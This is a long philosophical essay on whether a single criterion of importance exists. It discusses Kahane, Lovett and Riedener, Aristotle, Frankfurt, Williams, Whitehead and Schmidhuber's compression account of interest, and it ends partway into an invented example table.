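# Is There a Single Criterion of What Is Most Important?

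## The question and the meaning of "important"

Value theory, or axiology, is the part of philosophy that studies which things are good or bad and how they compare. Since antiquity, philosophers have argued over whether everything worth having is worth having for the same reason. Outside philosophy, people usually put the issue more bluntly, by claiming that one thing is the most important. Common candidates are happiness, the survival of humanity and, among scholars at least, knowledge. For example, someone might tell a friend to quit a miserable job because being happy matters most, or a campaigner might rank preventing human extinction above every other cause.

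Whether such a claim is true depends a good deal on what "important" means. In *Importance, Fame, And Death*, the Oxford philosopher Guy Kahane remarks that recent philosophers have written a lot about what makes a life meaningful but far less about what makes anything important, partly because they tend to confuse the two.

### Three claims in one sentence

"X is the most important thing" can express at least three different claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

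A speaker who calls X the most important thing may mean only that X ranks first among the things that matter. A person can believe this about the survival of humanity without having any theory of value, perhaps because she has noticed that nearly everything else she cares about, from music to justice, depends on people being alive.

Or the speaker may have in mind a criterion, a standard for deciding which of any two things is more important. If the criterion is how much happiness a thing produces, the top item on the list might be clean water or a vaccine. Happiness itself need not appear on the list, because it is the measure.

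The most ambitious claim is that one thing is valuable for its own sake and explains why anything else has value.

A single criterion of importance need not come with a single value or a single most important thing. A city council that scores proposals half on health and half on schooling has one criterion but cares about two things. A philosopher who thinks that pleasure explains all other value already has most of a criterion (more pleasure is better), but she has no top item, because what produces the most pleasure is a question of fact that no theory of value can settle. Similarly, an argument that extinction would be the worst disaster doesn't show that survival is valuable for its own sake.

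Final value is the value a thing has for its own sake, and instrumental value is the value it has because it leads to something else of value, as money does. Many writers say "intrinsic" where others say "final", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) treats "in itself" and "for its own sake" as two of several phrases for one idea. Korsgaard's *Two distinctions in goodness* (2012, first published in 1983), however, separates whether people value a thing as an end or as a means from whether its goodness is intrinsic or extrinsic. *A Distinction in Value* (1999) explains that if intrinsic value depends only on a thing's internal properties, as G. E. Moore held, then some things might have final value that is not intrinsic. For example, an author's manuscript might be worth keeping for its own sake because of who wrote it, which is not a fact about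 the paper and ink. "Final value" is the safer term because it leaves open where the value comes from.

Value monism holds that there is ultimately one final value, while value pluralism holds that there are several, none of which reduces to another. The best-known monist theory is hedonism, which holds that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself. Thomas Hurka's survey *Value Theory* (2014) names Epicurus as its ancient defender and Jeremy Bentham and Henry Sidgwick as modern ones. Hurka himself finds it hard to see all values reducing to a single fundamental one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* notes that monism is simpler, though possibly too simple for actual ethical life, and that pluralists must explain how people compare values that have nothing deeper in common.

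A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. This is roughly the definition in *Utility Functions*, a reference page on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning. The numbers can represent an order of preference without any explanation of the reasons for it.

A post on the same forum shows how quickly a writer can move from one of these claims to another. *The Truth Points to Itself, Part I* opens with the question "What is the most important thing?" and provisionally takes importance to be whatever a person's utility function tracks. The question then becomes which term in that function has the most utility attached to it. Asking which term ranks first comes only after assuming that a single function ranks them all. One commenter doubted that any one thing was most important. He took "most important" to mean most deserving of his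 attention, and pointed out that this would be sleep after three days without sleep and food after two days without food.

### Important to someone, and simply important

An obvious reply to the commenter is that sleep would then be the most important thing to him, and that nobody was asking about him. This reply relies on a distinction Bernard Williams drew in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) between being important to someone, which means that the person finds the thing important, and being simply important, which is not relative to anyone. Williams gives the example of Henry, a stamp collector. Completing his collection with a certain stamp may matter more to Henry than anything else, yet even he may see that the stamp is not simply important.

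So "X is the most important thing to me" may be true without settling whether X is simply important. It is harder to say what "simply important" means. Williams says it does not mean important to the universe, since in that sense nothing is. Nor does it mean that most human beings find the thing important, or that they ought to. He doubts that anyone can give an incontestable account, because the explanations people offer depend on what they already find important. This makes it hard to settle the matter by definition, since a hedonist and a scholar may each explain "important" in a way that favors their own candidate.

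Liu (2019), in *What matters, and why?*, a student newspaper column, quotes the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who says a thing may be important to a person either because he cares about it or for reasons that have nothing to do with whether he cares. Liu treats things important in the second way, such as food and shelter, as important absolutely. That does not seem to follow. Insulin is important to a diabetic even if he never thinks about it, but it is still important to him, and one can accept this without any view about what is important absolutely.

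Williams also separates importance from what he calls deliberative priority, the weight a consideration gets when someone is deciding what to do. No one can do much about some important things, and others are somebody else's business. Some matter so much that they should never come up at all. Williams imagines a man who, in a discussion of how to deal with business rivals, says that of course they could have the rivals killed but should set that option aside. People would be uneasy with him for raising it. The distinction also applies to happiness as a candidate for the most important thing. A utilitarian thinks it is important that there be as much welfare as possible, but whether people produce more welfare by thinking about it or about something else is an empirical question. So showing that happiness is the most important thing does not yet show that anyone should aim at it.

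Williams says that people naturally call one thing morally important and another aesthetically important, but that there must in the end be a question of whether one kind of importance is more important than another. He does not say how to answer it.

### Importance as a difference to value

Williams left the absolute notion of importance unexplained. Kahane's *Importance, Value, and Causal Impact* (2021) proposes an explanation, which he calls the Value Impact view. It starts from the thought that important things make a difference, which is almost all that exercise, a revealing slip of the tongue, Hitler and the Enlightenment have in common. But many differences are trivial, and an account that counted only important differences would be circular, so Kahane counts differences to final value. (He writes "intrinsic" but explains that he means what Korsgaard calls final value.) On this view,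 a thing's importance in a domain depends on how much difference it makes to the overall value there, compared with the other things in that domain. The greater the difference, the more attention and concern the thing deserves.

"Overall value" here is the balance of good and bad, and harm counts as much as benefit, so Hitler is immensely important on the Value Impact view. The view therefore differs somewhat from the way people use the sentence "happiness is the most important thing", which they nearly always mean as a recommendation. If happiness can make the largest difference to how good a life is, agony can presumably make as large a difference for the worse.

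Kahane allows two ways to measure the difference a thing makes. One can add up the value it brings about in the actual world, or ask how much value the world would have gained or lost without it. These can give very different answers. A medical discovery may have brought about enormous good, but if a rival team was a month behind, the world without it would have lost only a month of that good. A different problem is that if the good and harm Napoleon did roughly cancel out, his net difference to value is small, though nobody doubts his historical importance. In *Importance, Fame, And Death*, Kahane suggests counting the difference Napoleon made to which good and bad things there were, but admits he is not sure this solves the problem.

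The reference to a domain matters just as much, because the same event can be important in one domain and unimportant in another. The slip of the tongue that offends a client, loses the sale and perhaps derails a career is important relative to the sale, the career and the family's prospects, but not relative to the news or to history.

A thing's importance also depends on what else there is, not only on its own effects. Ben Jonson was an important figure in Elizabethan literature, but he would have been far more important had Shakespeare died very young, even if Jonson's plays and their influence had been the same. Kahane compares "important" with words like "small" and "expensive". To judge whether an object is small for the room it is in, one has to know what else is in the room as well as the object's dimensions.

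Being important means deserving attention and concern in proportion to that importance, but only from people concerned with the domain. Someone who isn't concerned with Moldovan history, for example, may properly know nothing about even its immensely important events.

Kahane uses a headache to show that importance and value are different properties. A headache is bad in itself. A slip of the tongue has much less value or disvalue in itself, but its effects can make it far more important than the headache. The distinction applies to all three candidates. The survival of humanity could be the most important thing even if it had no value in itself, provided that enough good depends on it. Knowledge could be valuable in itself and still matter less than a sewage system, which has no such value. Whether something is good in itself and whether it is important therefore need separate arguments.

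Kahane answers two objections to tying importance to value. The first is that people say studying is important for passing an exam, or a cogwheel is important for the working of a clock, without supposing that the exam or the clock has any value. Kahane treats these uses as merely descriptive. Something might be important for counting blades of grass, but that gives nobody a reason to attend to it unless they already want to count grass. The second objection is that all people are equally important, which seems to leave no room for ranking Confucius above a modern office worker. Kahane replies that equal moral status is a different notion, which concerns the weight each person should get in moral deliberation. He concedes that this is a normative sense of "important" that his account does not cover. Anyone who says that happiness is most important, and means that it should weigh most when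 people decide, is therefore using the sense that Kahane sets aside.

### Causal impact without value

A natural rival account leaves out value and equates importance with causal power. Nick Hughes holds something like this about importance on the largest scale. He thinks people feel insignificant when they look at the night sky because they can have no effect on what they see there. He points out that a body of moist, warm air can be significant in the events that lead to a hurricane, regardless of what anyone thinks of hurricanes.

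Kahane tests the idea with an imaginary device that changes the orbits of planets in faraway galaxies. No life exists or ever could exist on those planets, so changing their orbits makes nothing better or worse. The device's operators would have vast causal reach and might briefly feel grand, but they would have no reason to move the planets one way rather than another. Kahane thinks it would soon be plain that the device had made nobody important. This seems right as far as it goes. The air mass and the hurricane seem to be the same kind of case as the cogwheel and the clock.

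Robert Nozick and David Benatar appear to hold a mixed view, on which something is important only if it makes a difference to value through its causal effects on the relevant scale. Kahane's best case against this view is a modestly pleasant life that ends in a short period of extraordinary suffering. The suffering has no effect on the years before it, but it makes the whole life much worse, and no account of that life could leave it out. A part can therefore make a large difference to the value of a whole without causing anything elsewhere in it.

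This matters a great deal for survival as a candidate. Suppose that life on Earth has final value and nothing elsewhere does. Then life on Earth makes all the difference to the value of the universe, even if no human ever leaves the planet. Kahane acknowledges that this conclusion is conditional. If the universe is full of intelligent life, he thinks humanity almost certainly has no importance on a cosmic scale. So the cosmic importance of human survival depends partly on whether there is intelligent life elsewhere, which is a question for astronomers.

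Benatar objects that being the most valuable thing in the universe would not make humanity immensely valuable, just as a whale with the longest lifespan anywhere would still live briefly by cosmic standards. Kahane accepts this point about value but denies that it applies to importance, which he has treated as comparative from the start. A hostile reader might take this as a reason to be wary of the word "most", since on Kahane's account the most important thing in a universe with little of value could itself have little value.

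### Importance as a share of the world's value

Lovett and Riedener (2019), in *On Keeping Things in Proportion*, take the comparison further and turn it into a fraction. They begin with a donor who gives one hundred dollars to the Red Cross and saves Joanna, a famine victim, then learns that millions of others face starvation and feels that the gift mattered less than it had seemed. Peter Singer and William MacAskill, among others, have dismissed this feeling as a confusion. Lovett and Riedener think it may be sound, and they call the view that supports it Proportionalism:

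I(f) = NM(f) / NM(U)

Here f is any fact and U is the whole universe. NM stands for "normative mass", which is how much a thing contains of whatever matters in itself. If only joy and suffering matter in themselves, a long marriage with plenty of both has a large normative mass and a headache has a small one. I(f) is the importance of f, which they understand as the most that anyone may fittingly care about it.

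If one happy life is the unit of mass and nothing else matters, then adding one happy life to a world that already holds ten has an importance of 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Adding the same life to a world that holds ten billion has an importance of roughly one ten-billionth. The new person is equally happy in both worlds, but the addition is about 900 million times less important in the crowded one. On the simpler view that importance equals mass, which Lovett and Riedener call Intrinsicism, the new life has an importance of 1 in both worlds.

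Despite this disagreement, Intrinsicism and Proportionalism rank things in the same order within any one world, because Proportionalism divides every mass by the same total. Someone who only wants to know what is most important in the actual world therefore need not choose between them. Other formulas can change the order. Suppose importance were the distance between a thing's mass and the average. If the average were 3, a very good life of mass 10 would score 7 and a dull life of mass 2 would score 1. If archaeologists then found that the ancient Egyptians had lived so well that the average was 8, the scores would become 2 and 6, and the dull life would rank higher. Lovett and Riedener reject this formula as implausible, and they seem right to do so.

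Their own view has a strange result when it compares things in different worlds. A headache that is the only thing that ever happens has a share of 1, so it is more important than a murder in a world full of joys and sorrows, which has a minute share. They accept this result and offer an argument for the view that leads to it. Concern is fitting when it is proportional to mass, so that twice the mass gets twice the concern. A human being has only so much concern to give, so in a world where more matters, each thing must get less, or something else will get less than its due.

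This argument depends heavily on the limit on human feeling. Lovett and Riedener allow that a god might care without bound, and their argument gives such a being no reason to care less about Joanna because others are starving too. This makes Proportionalism look more like a rule for dividing limited concern than an account of what importance is. They could answer that importance, in their sense, just is a ceiling on fitting concern, but that sense would be rather different from what Williams meant by "simply important".

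Normative mass also differs considerably from Kahane's notion, because it is what a fact contains, not what the fact leads to. As written, the formula makes the headache more important than the slip of the tongue, since the slip contains hardly any joy or suffering. But it works better for upheavals like Napoleon's wars, because joy and suffering both add to the mass instead of cancelling out.

### Filling in the claim

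A person who says that X is the most important thing therefore has some blanks to fill in before anyone can judge the claim.

One question is to whom the thing is important. If the answer is "to me", then Henry's stamp qualifies, and so does the commenter's sleep, for one night. Lovett and Riedener describe a version of their view on which each person has a separate ranking, because a wine collection may be important to its owner and to no one else. If the answer is that it is simply important, and not to anyone in particular, the person making the claim is relying on a notion that Williams thought no one could define to everyone's satisfaction.

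Another is the domain, which is easy to choose misleadingly without noticing. In a study by Daniel Bartels that Lovett and Riedener describe, people chose between a programme that would save 225 of 230 lives at risk and one that would save 230 of 920. Almost half chose the programme that saved fewer people, apparently because it saved 98 per cent of the group rather than 25. Choosing a narrow domain can make something seem more important in a similar way. Knowledge may well be the most important thing in the life of a university, but that is no evidence of how important it is in human life generally.

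The last blank is what X is compared with. The alternatives need some restriction, because on the share formula the universe as a whole has an importance of 1 and nothing can rank above it. The things compared also have to be separate from one another. Much of the value of humanity's survival lies in the happiness and knowledge that survivors would have, so anyone who ranks survival above happiness should say whose happiness, and over what period, or the same goods will be counted on both sides. One claim specific enough to debate is "Preventing extinction this century would make more difference to the total value of human history than doubling the happiness of everyone now alive." It may be false, and it leaves open whether survival has any value of its own.

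## Whether the same thing is most important for everyone

People devote their lives to very different things, which makes it awkward to say that one thing is most important for all of them. An old reply is that everyone ultimately wants the same thing and they differ only about the means. Aristotle gave the best-known argument for something like this.

### Aristotle's argument for a chief good

In *Nicomachean Ethics, Book I*, Aristotle observes that some activities serve others. Bridle-makers make bridles for riders, cavalrymen ride because a general needs them, and the general wants to win a war. Aristotle ranks each later end above the earlier one because people pursue the earlier one for the sake of the later one. He then argues that if people want some end for its own sake, and want everything else for the sake of it, that end must be the chief good. The argument also assumes that people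 do not choose everything for the sake of something else, since otherwise the series would never stop and their desire would be "empty and vain". Aristotle adds that knowing what the chief good is would help people live well, as having a target helps an archer.

Many readers take the remark about the endless series as Aristotle's reason for thinking that there is such an end. On their reading, the argument goes like this:

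1. People pursue some things for the sake of others.
2. No such chain can go on forever, or desire would be pointless.
3. So every chain stops at something that people want for its own sake.
4. So there is one thing at which every chain stops.

The last step is a fallacy, because every chain of purposes can end somewhere without all of them ending in the same place. Every child has a mother, but no woman is the mother of every child. Similarly, a man may save money to visit his daughter and practise scales to play Bach. The first chain ends with his daughter's company and the second with the music.

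Whether Aristotle actually makes this mistake is less clear. Hardie (1965), in *The Final Good in Aristotle's Ethics*, says that nobody has to read the sentence as a proof that there is only one such end, since it may only say what would follow if there were one. Vranas (2005), in *Aristotle on the Best Good*, quotes J. L. Ackrill's answer to readings of this kind, which is that the remark about the endless series would then serve no purpose. Vranas finds a purpose for it. He takes Aristotle to be relying on two separate suppositions:

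- A: there is an end for the sake of which people pursue every end.
- B: there is an end that people pursue for the sake of nothing else.

Neither A nor B implies the other. But if A is true, every end except the universal one serves it, so only the universal end can serve nothing further, as B requires. There can't be two universal ends, because each would then serve the other. So A and B together guarantee exactly one end that everything else serves and that serves nothing further, which does sound like a chief good.

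Other scholars clear Aristotle of the fallacy in different ways. *The Alleged Fallacy in Nicomachean Ethics I.2* reads him as describing a branching tree of some, but not necessarily all, purposive activities. *Revisiting the Boy-and-Girl Fallacy at Nicomachean Ethics I 2* (2021) argues that his reasoning is sound if we read the conclusion as a particular manuscript suggests.

These defences don't help much in deciding whether there is a single most important thing. On Vranas's reading, Aristotle doesn't derive A from B, so A needs other support. Vranas points out that Aristotle does offer some, since he thinks that politics directs all other pursuits and that its end includes theirs. But as Hardie says, a subordinate activity can also be worth doing for its own sake. For example, riding has military uses, but people also ride for fun.

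Even the claim that every chain stops somewhere has a gap. A chain can be finite and still have no last member if it runs in a circle, as when a man works to earn money, earns money to eat, and eats so he can work. Vranas thinks several commentators missed this. Sarah Broadie and Christopher Rowe answer that someone in such a circle gains nothing he really wants. Vranas replies that he might also want some of the things in the circle for their own sakes, as the man would if he simply liked eating.

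Even if all of one person's pursuits lead to a single end, another person's pursuits could all lead to a different one. So someone who thinks that the same thing is most important for everyone has to show both that each person's pursuits lead to a single end and that this end is the same for everyone.

### One end or many

Hardie separates two questions that Aristotle treats as one: how far people plan their lives, and how far they give one desired object a dominating place in the plan. He thinks very few people's lives are dominated by a single end, even roughly. He offers Disraeli, with his political ambition, and Henry James, with the novel, as possible examples. Many others plan their lives by setting priorities among several things they want, or by giving those things equal consideration.

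Hardie distinguishes two ideas of what a final end could be. An inclusive end is a plan for satisfying a person's various desires together, as fully and harmoniously as possible, while a dominant end is the object of one chief desire. Hardie thinks that Aristotle sometimes moves tentatively towards the inclusive idea, but that his explicit view is dominant, with philosophy as the chief end. Hardie calls this view a mistake because he thinks the best life for a person can't consist in getting one thing, even philosophy, and losing everything else.

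Ackrill (1980), in *Aristotle on Eudaimonia*, defends Aristotle by interpreting *eudaimonia*, usually translated as "happiness", as an inclusive end. On this reading, happiness is the most final end because it includes all the other final ends. A person can want friendship both for its own sake and for the sake of happiness, because friendship is a part of happiness rather than a means to it, just as someone can enjoy soup both for its own sake and as part of dinner.

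A passage in Aristotle supports the view that happiness includes more than one good. He says that happiness is not one good among others, since adding even the smallest good to it would then make it more desirable. If happiness were philosophy alone, adding a pleasant lunch would improve it, so happiness must already include such goods. But Aristotle also says that the human good is activity in accordance with virtue and, if there are several virtues, with the "best and most complete". Ackrill takes this to mean all the virtues together. Hardie takes it to mean theoretical wisdom, and cites Book X, where Aristotle says that only theoretical activity makes people really happy. Ackrill's reading gives Aristotle the better view, but Hardie's seems to fit Book X more easily.

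Neither reading helps much in finding one thing that matters most to everybody. A dominant end could be that one thing, but philosophy is a bad candidate for most people, and Hardie notes that some have very little capacity for theory. An inclusive end is much more plausible, but it is made up of several things and doesn't settle how much of each a life should have. Two women may both want as much friendship and as much music as possible, and still disagree about whether to move to a city where they would have a good orchestra but no friends.

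Aristotle argues that the human good is the same for everyone. A good flute-player does well what flute-players do, so if human beings have a characteristic activity, a good human life consists in doing it well. He looks for an activity that plants and animals don't share, and settles on activity that involves reason. Hardie objects that nobody designed human beings for a purpose. He adds that what distinguishes them is rationality in a general sense, such as the ability to plan a life, but a planned life can contain almost anything.

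### How a description can produce agreement

Aristotle noticed that nearly everyone says the highest good is happiness, but they disagree about what happiness is. Some say it is pleasure, others wealth or honour. The same man may say health when he is ill and wealth when he is poor. Aristotle admits that calling happiness the chief good seems a platitude until someone explains what happiness is.

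Ackrill has a good explanation of the verbal agreement. He thinks *eudaimonia* means something much closer to "the best possible life" than to "comfort" or "pleasure", and of course everyone wants the best possible life. Someone who said he would rather have a worse one would probably be using the words in an unusual sense.

In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas argued in his *Summa Theologiae* that all people have the same last end in the sense that they all seek a complete good, but that they seek it in different things, such as riches or pleasure. He also argued that nobody can have several last ends at once, since a complete good would leave nothing else to want, and that people want whatever they want for the sake of their last end.

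Aquinas thought that only God actually fits the description, so on his view people can be mistaken about where their complete good lies. But they can't tell from the shared description which of them is mistaken.

This suggests testing a claim such as "happiness is what matters most to everyone" by asking what someone would have to say to disagree with it. If "happiness" means pleasure, a novelist can disagree by saying that she would give up a good deal of pleasure to finish her book. If the reply is that finishing the book is her happiness, then anything she put first would count as happiness, and the claim is empty. Aristotle's discussion of honour is better in this respect, because he treats honour as something that could fail to be the good. He argues, perhaps wrongly, that honour depends on the people who give it, while the good should be a person's own and hard to take away.

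### Ends that come from love

Harry Frankfurt accepts that people need final ends but denies that everyone must have the same ones. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, Frankfurt (2004) begins by distinguishing wanting from caring. Someone may want to flick a crumb off the table and not mind if the desire disappears, but if he cares about something, he also wants to go on wanting it. For Frankfurt, love is an involuntary kind of caring about a particular thing for its own sake. That thing can be a person, a tradition, an ideal or nearly anything else. He thinks final ends come from love, and since people love different things, their final ends differ.

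On Frankfurt's view, something can be important to people without their knowing it. The ancient Greeks had never heard of vitamins, so they could not have cared about them, but vitamins were still important to the Greeks because they cared about health and needed vitamins to have it. Frankfurt denies that anything can be important to a person without some link to what that person cares about.

Frankfurt calls the opposing view normative realism. On this view, some things are important whatever anyone cares about. He rejects it partly because he thinks that attempts to prove such importance lead to a regress. But he also tries to explain why realism is attractive. People can't help caring about certain things, including staying alive, avoiding crippling injury, having some contact with others, and being free from chronic suffering and endless boredom. Because people can't simply decide to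 stop caring about these things, their importance feels as if it comes from outside.

Frankfurt's main example is survival. He thinks almost everyone treats the fact that an action would save their life as a reason to do it, and that they need no argument for this, because they love living. He criticises Bernard Williams for saying that a person needs projects to have a reason to go on living. Frankfurt thinks this reverses the order, since people look for worthwhile projects because they are going to go on living and would rather not be bored. This seems right about most people most of the time.

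Survival is therefore probably the best candidate for an end that everyone shares, but this doesn't show that it is the most important thing for everyone. Frankfurt says only that self-preservation always counts for something, and that a person can have better reasons to do something else. The life each person loves here is also their own. If two people are fighting over one life jacket, survival matters most to both, but each wants to save their own life. It would take another argument to show that everyone shares a concern for the survival of humanity, which a person running for their life might care about very little.

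Frankfurt also doubts that morality is the most important thing for everyone. Morality is mainly about how people treat one another, and he knows of no convincing argument that this must always override everything else in a person's life. Someone could know exactly what morality requires and still have to decide how much to care about it.

### Whether people can care about the wrong things

Benbaji (2001), in *The Moral. The Personal, and the Importance of What We Care About*, argues against the principle that whatever a person cares about is important to him. Benbaji grants that caring can make a thing important. But it can also blind a person to what is really important to him, and then it only strengthens his false belief.

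Suppose a man is so absorbed in a feud with his neighbour that he hardly notices that his son is unhappy. If the man loves his son, Frankfurt can say that he has misjudged which of the two he loves more. Frankfurt says that people often misjudge themselves in this way. The case is harder if the man has stopped caring about his son and nothing else he loves depends on the boy. Then Frankfurt seems to have to say that the son is no longer important to him. Benbaji's principle about blindness allows a different answer, that the son is still important to him but he can't see it. But this answer needs an account of what makes the son important to him, if it isn't anything he cares about.

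In *The Possibility of Love Independent Reasons*, Suikkanen gives a much worse case, that of a rapist who loves neither his victim nor any moral ideal. On Frankfurt's view, as Suikkanen reads it, this man has no reason not to commit the rape. Suikkanen says he is as certain that the man has such a reason as he is that he himself has hands. So unless Frankfurt's premises are even more certain, it is sensible to conclude that one of them is false.

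Frankfurt can reply that the rape is still wicked and that others will rightly blame the man for it. Suikkanen accepts this but says that it does not answer the objection, because the wickedness still gives the man no reason to stop. Appealing to the things that all humans love does not help either. The man can love his health, his friends and his own survival, and the rape need not damage any of them.

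Mark Schroeder's theory gives such a man a reason more easily, but it may be the wrong sort of reason. Schroeder holds that any desire can supply reasons, however slight. Suikkanen gives the example of a rapist who would like to know what has become of his old classmates. One of them is on the eight o'clock news, which the man will miss if he commits the rape, so he has a reason not to do it. With enough desires to draw on, perhaps everyone has some reason of this kind. But nobody thinks that the television news is what makes rape important to avoid, so, as with "happiness", this universal answer would not address what people were asking about.

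Suikkanen's objection seems strong against the claim that all reasons come from love, but it is much weaker as support for a single most important thing. If everyone has a reason not to commit rape, whatever they love, then at least one consideration applies to everyone. It doesn't follow that the same thing should come first in everyone's life, since the novelist, a nurse and a monk can all avoid rape while putting different things first.

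### What agreement in surveys would show

If most people in most countries gave the same answer when asked what is most important, that would be worth knowing, but it would be easy to misread.

People's answers call for caution because they may depend on what people lack at the time, as with Aristotle's sick man, who names health. The wording of the question is another reason for caution, since many people may answer an open question with "happiness" and mean different things by it, while a fixed list misses anything its designers left off.

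Countries can also have similar average rankings even when people within each country disagree widely about what is most important. Suppose that in each of two countries, half the people rate family at 10 and work at 4, while the other half rate family at 4 and work at 9. Both countries then average 7 for family and 6.5 for work, so family ranks first in both, although half the people in each put work first.

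Even if everyone really did agree on what is most important, their agreement would be evidence about what people find important, which Williams distinguished from what is simply important. Frankfurt's vitamin example shows that what is important to someone can also differ from what that person finds important. Vitamins were important to the ancient Greeks, who did not know that vitamins existed.

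Surveys can still be useful. For Frankfurt, what a person should care about depends on what he does care about, which is a question of fact, so a careful survey could supply part of the answer. A realist can also treat widespread agreement as some evidence of what is important, particularly if people reached it independently. But if natural selection gave everyone a love of living, as Frankfurt supposes, people would agree that survival matters even if it mattered only because they cared about it.

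### Whether reflection would bring agreement

A better test might be what people would consider most important if they knew all the facts and reasoned carefully. Many disagreements would probably shrink. A man who puts his career first because he thinks it will make his children admire him may change his mind if they tell him it doesn't. Frankfurt allows for such correction. Someone who cares about both worldly success and peace of mind may discover that they conflict, and then find out which he loves more by learning what each involves.

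The realist expects such corrections to go further. If some things are important independently of what anyone cares about, people can be right or wrong about them, and the views of those who reflect well should tend to converge as they make fewer mistakes. Robert Adams, whom Frankfurt quotes, thinks that our habit of checking our views about what matters for errors supports realism. Frankfurt replies that people can be wrong about their own wills, so they would have plenty of errors to correct even if nothing were important independently of what people care about.

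Williams gives a reason to doubt that reflection would produce agreement. On his theory, as Suikkanen summarises it, a person has a reason to do something only if it serves a motive he already has, or one he could reach from his existing motives by sound deliberation. Becoming better informed and more coherent can change a person's motives, but the new ones still depend on those he started with. Williams imagines a husband who treats his wife badly and has no motive that could lead him, even after careful thought, to treat her better. Williams would call him selfish and brutal, but would not say that he has a reason to be nicer.

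Frankfurt similarly thinks that once people know all they can about themselves and the things they love, there is nothing further for them to get right. If they still disagree, they may have to separate or fight. He calls this discouraging but says it is "just a fact of life".

One could avoid this outcome by being strict about who counts as reflecting well. Frankfurt does something like this. David Hume said it would not be contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on his finger. Frankfurt answers that such a person may be perfectly logical but has a defective will, and that no rational person ever pursues death or misery for its own sake. This may be a reasonable way to use the word "rational", but it makes agreement among rational people much less informative, because anyone who loved misery would not count as rational. Someone who predicts that all ideal thinkers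 would agree should therefore be able to say what makes a thinker ideal without mentioning what the thinker ends up valuing.

Finding out whether such a prediction is true wouldn't settle what is simply important. Agreement might come from a common human nature, and creatures with a different nature might reflect just as carefully and agree on something else. Lasting disagreement wouldn't refute the realist, who can say that the brutal husband is still mistaken even though no reasoning will persuade him. But the realist then has to explain how other people can know about the mistake if no amount of reflection would reveal it to him.

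Agreement after reflection might also be less complete than it sounds. Frankfurt says that love is for a particular thing and accepts no substitute, however similar. Two mothers may both conclude that "my children" matter most, but each means her own children and would rescue them from a river first.

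## Telling the important from the interesting

A historian who has spent thirty years on the Hanseatic League will probably say that it mattered a great deal. She may be right, but she would probably say so even if it had not. If reflection is to bring people to agree about what is most important, it has to start from what they have noticed, and people tend to notice what interests them.

The important and the interesting are easy to confuse because both involve attention. On Kahane's account, important things deserve attention, whereas interesting things get it whether they deserve it or not. Being absorbed in something feels much the same whether or not it deserves attention. People also take up many questions, perhaps including the question of what is most important, because they find them interesting, as they might a crossword. The word "interest" adds to the confusion because it can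 mean either a person's benefit, as when a vaccination is in a toddler's interest, or their curiosity.

### Whitehead's distinction

In *Modes of Thought* (1938), the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead denies that anyone can fully define importance. As a first attempt, he defines it as interest that a person feels strongly enough to express in public. He calls this inadequate because importance has two aspects, one based on individual details, which the word "interest" suggests, and one based on the unity of the universe, which the word "importance" tends to suggest. For example, a juror may find a witness's extraordinary moustache interesting and remember it better than anything the witness said, but the jury has to decide how the testimony fits with everything else in the case.

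Whitehead sometimes uses "interest" as a synonym for "importance". He also argues that concentrating on one thing means disregarding others, and that nobody can keep doing this without some sense that the thing is important. If he is right, the historian could not have studied the Hanseatic League for so long without feeling that it was important, so her feeling is rather poor evidence that it was.

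Stanway (1992), in *Whitehead on the Concept of 'Importance'*, reads interest and importance as two aspects of importance itself. On his reading, details are trivial by themselves, but a sense of importance that neglects them is only "noble sentiments". He thinks modern people tend to identify importance with the details, so he isn't surprised when something that vividly holds their attention one day seems insignificant later.

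Whitehead also warns that people have mistaken morality, logic, religion and art for the whole of importance, when each is only one species of it. He describes seeing *Carmen* with a girl who had just turned ten. As they came out, she asked her great-aunt whether the people in the opera were really good, and both adults avoided the question by looking for the car. For Whitehead, their enjoyment of the performance had nothing to do with the morals of smugglers. Someone who took morality for the whole of importance would have to say that the afternoon mattered only for its effect on somebody's character.

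Anyone who proposes a single criterion should take this warning seriously, since a moralist and a painter may each propose the kind of importance they deal with every day. But Whitehead himself thinks that all process in nature has a single aim, importance, and that morality consists in directing process so as to get as much importance as possible. This aim seems too general to rank anything. Nobody could use it to work out how much great music would make up for a given amount of dishonesty.

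### What makes a thing interesting

Psychologists have asked the narrower question of why a person finds one thing interesting and not another. According to appraisal theories, an emotion depends on how someone evaluates an event. In Paul Silvia's appraisal theory of interest, a person finds something interesting when they judge it to be new or complex and feel able to understand it. A page from a physics journal would be new to most people, but it wouldn't interest them because they couldn't follow it. A page of multiplication tables wouldn't interest them either, because it would seem neither new nor complex.

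Dukes, Audrin and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing competing characterizations suggests there might be more than one type*, tested whether two evaluations were enough. They had 66 people read passages from a popular book about relationships, and they questioned 200 people leaving cinemas and 189 leaving ice-hockey matches. Another 41 people kept a diary of interesting things for a week, and 496 described a recent interesting event online. In every study, people reported more interest in things that were more relevant to their own goals. In the online study, goal relevance was the only one of five evaluations that still predicted interest when the researchers considered all five together.

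This supports only a modest connection between interest and what is important to someone. Participants rated both interest and relevance in the same questionnaire, so a good evening out could have raised both ratings. In the online study, all five evaluations together explained only about 18 per cent of the variation in interest. Dukes and colleagues also found signs of more than one type of interest, including a possible morbid type, as when drivers slow down to look at a car accident for reasons other than its importance to the people in it.

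### Interest as learning

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, gives a mathematical account of interest. He imagines an observer who stores everything he has seen and keeps looking for regularities that would let him store it in fewer bits, a bit being a single 0 or 1. Newton's law of gravity, for instance, lets a physicist record a great many falling apples very briefly, because the law already predicts most of what each apple does. Schmidhuber's formula is:

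I(D, O(t)) ∼ ∂B(D, O(t)) / ∂t

D is the data and O(t) is the observer at time t, including what he has learned so far. B is the beauty of the data to that observer, which increases as he needs fewer bits to record them. (One sentence in the paper makes beauty proportional to the number of bits, but the examples require the reverse.) I is interestingness, the rate at which B is rising. So the data are interesting while the observer is learning to record them in fewer bits, however simple or complicated they are at first.

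When time passes in steps, the simplest version of the measure is the number of bits the observer needed with his old method minus the number he needs with his new one. Schmidhuber insists on testing both methods on the same data, since otherwise the observer could seem to improve just because the newer data were easier.

Suppose someone spends four hours studying three rows of 1,000 binary digits. The table gives invented figures for the number of bits he needs to record each row, including the bits for any rule he uses.

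| Row | At the start | After 1 hour | After 2 hours | After 3 hours | After 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
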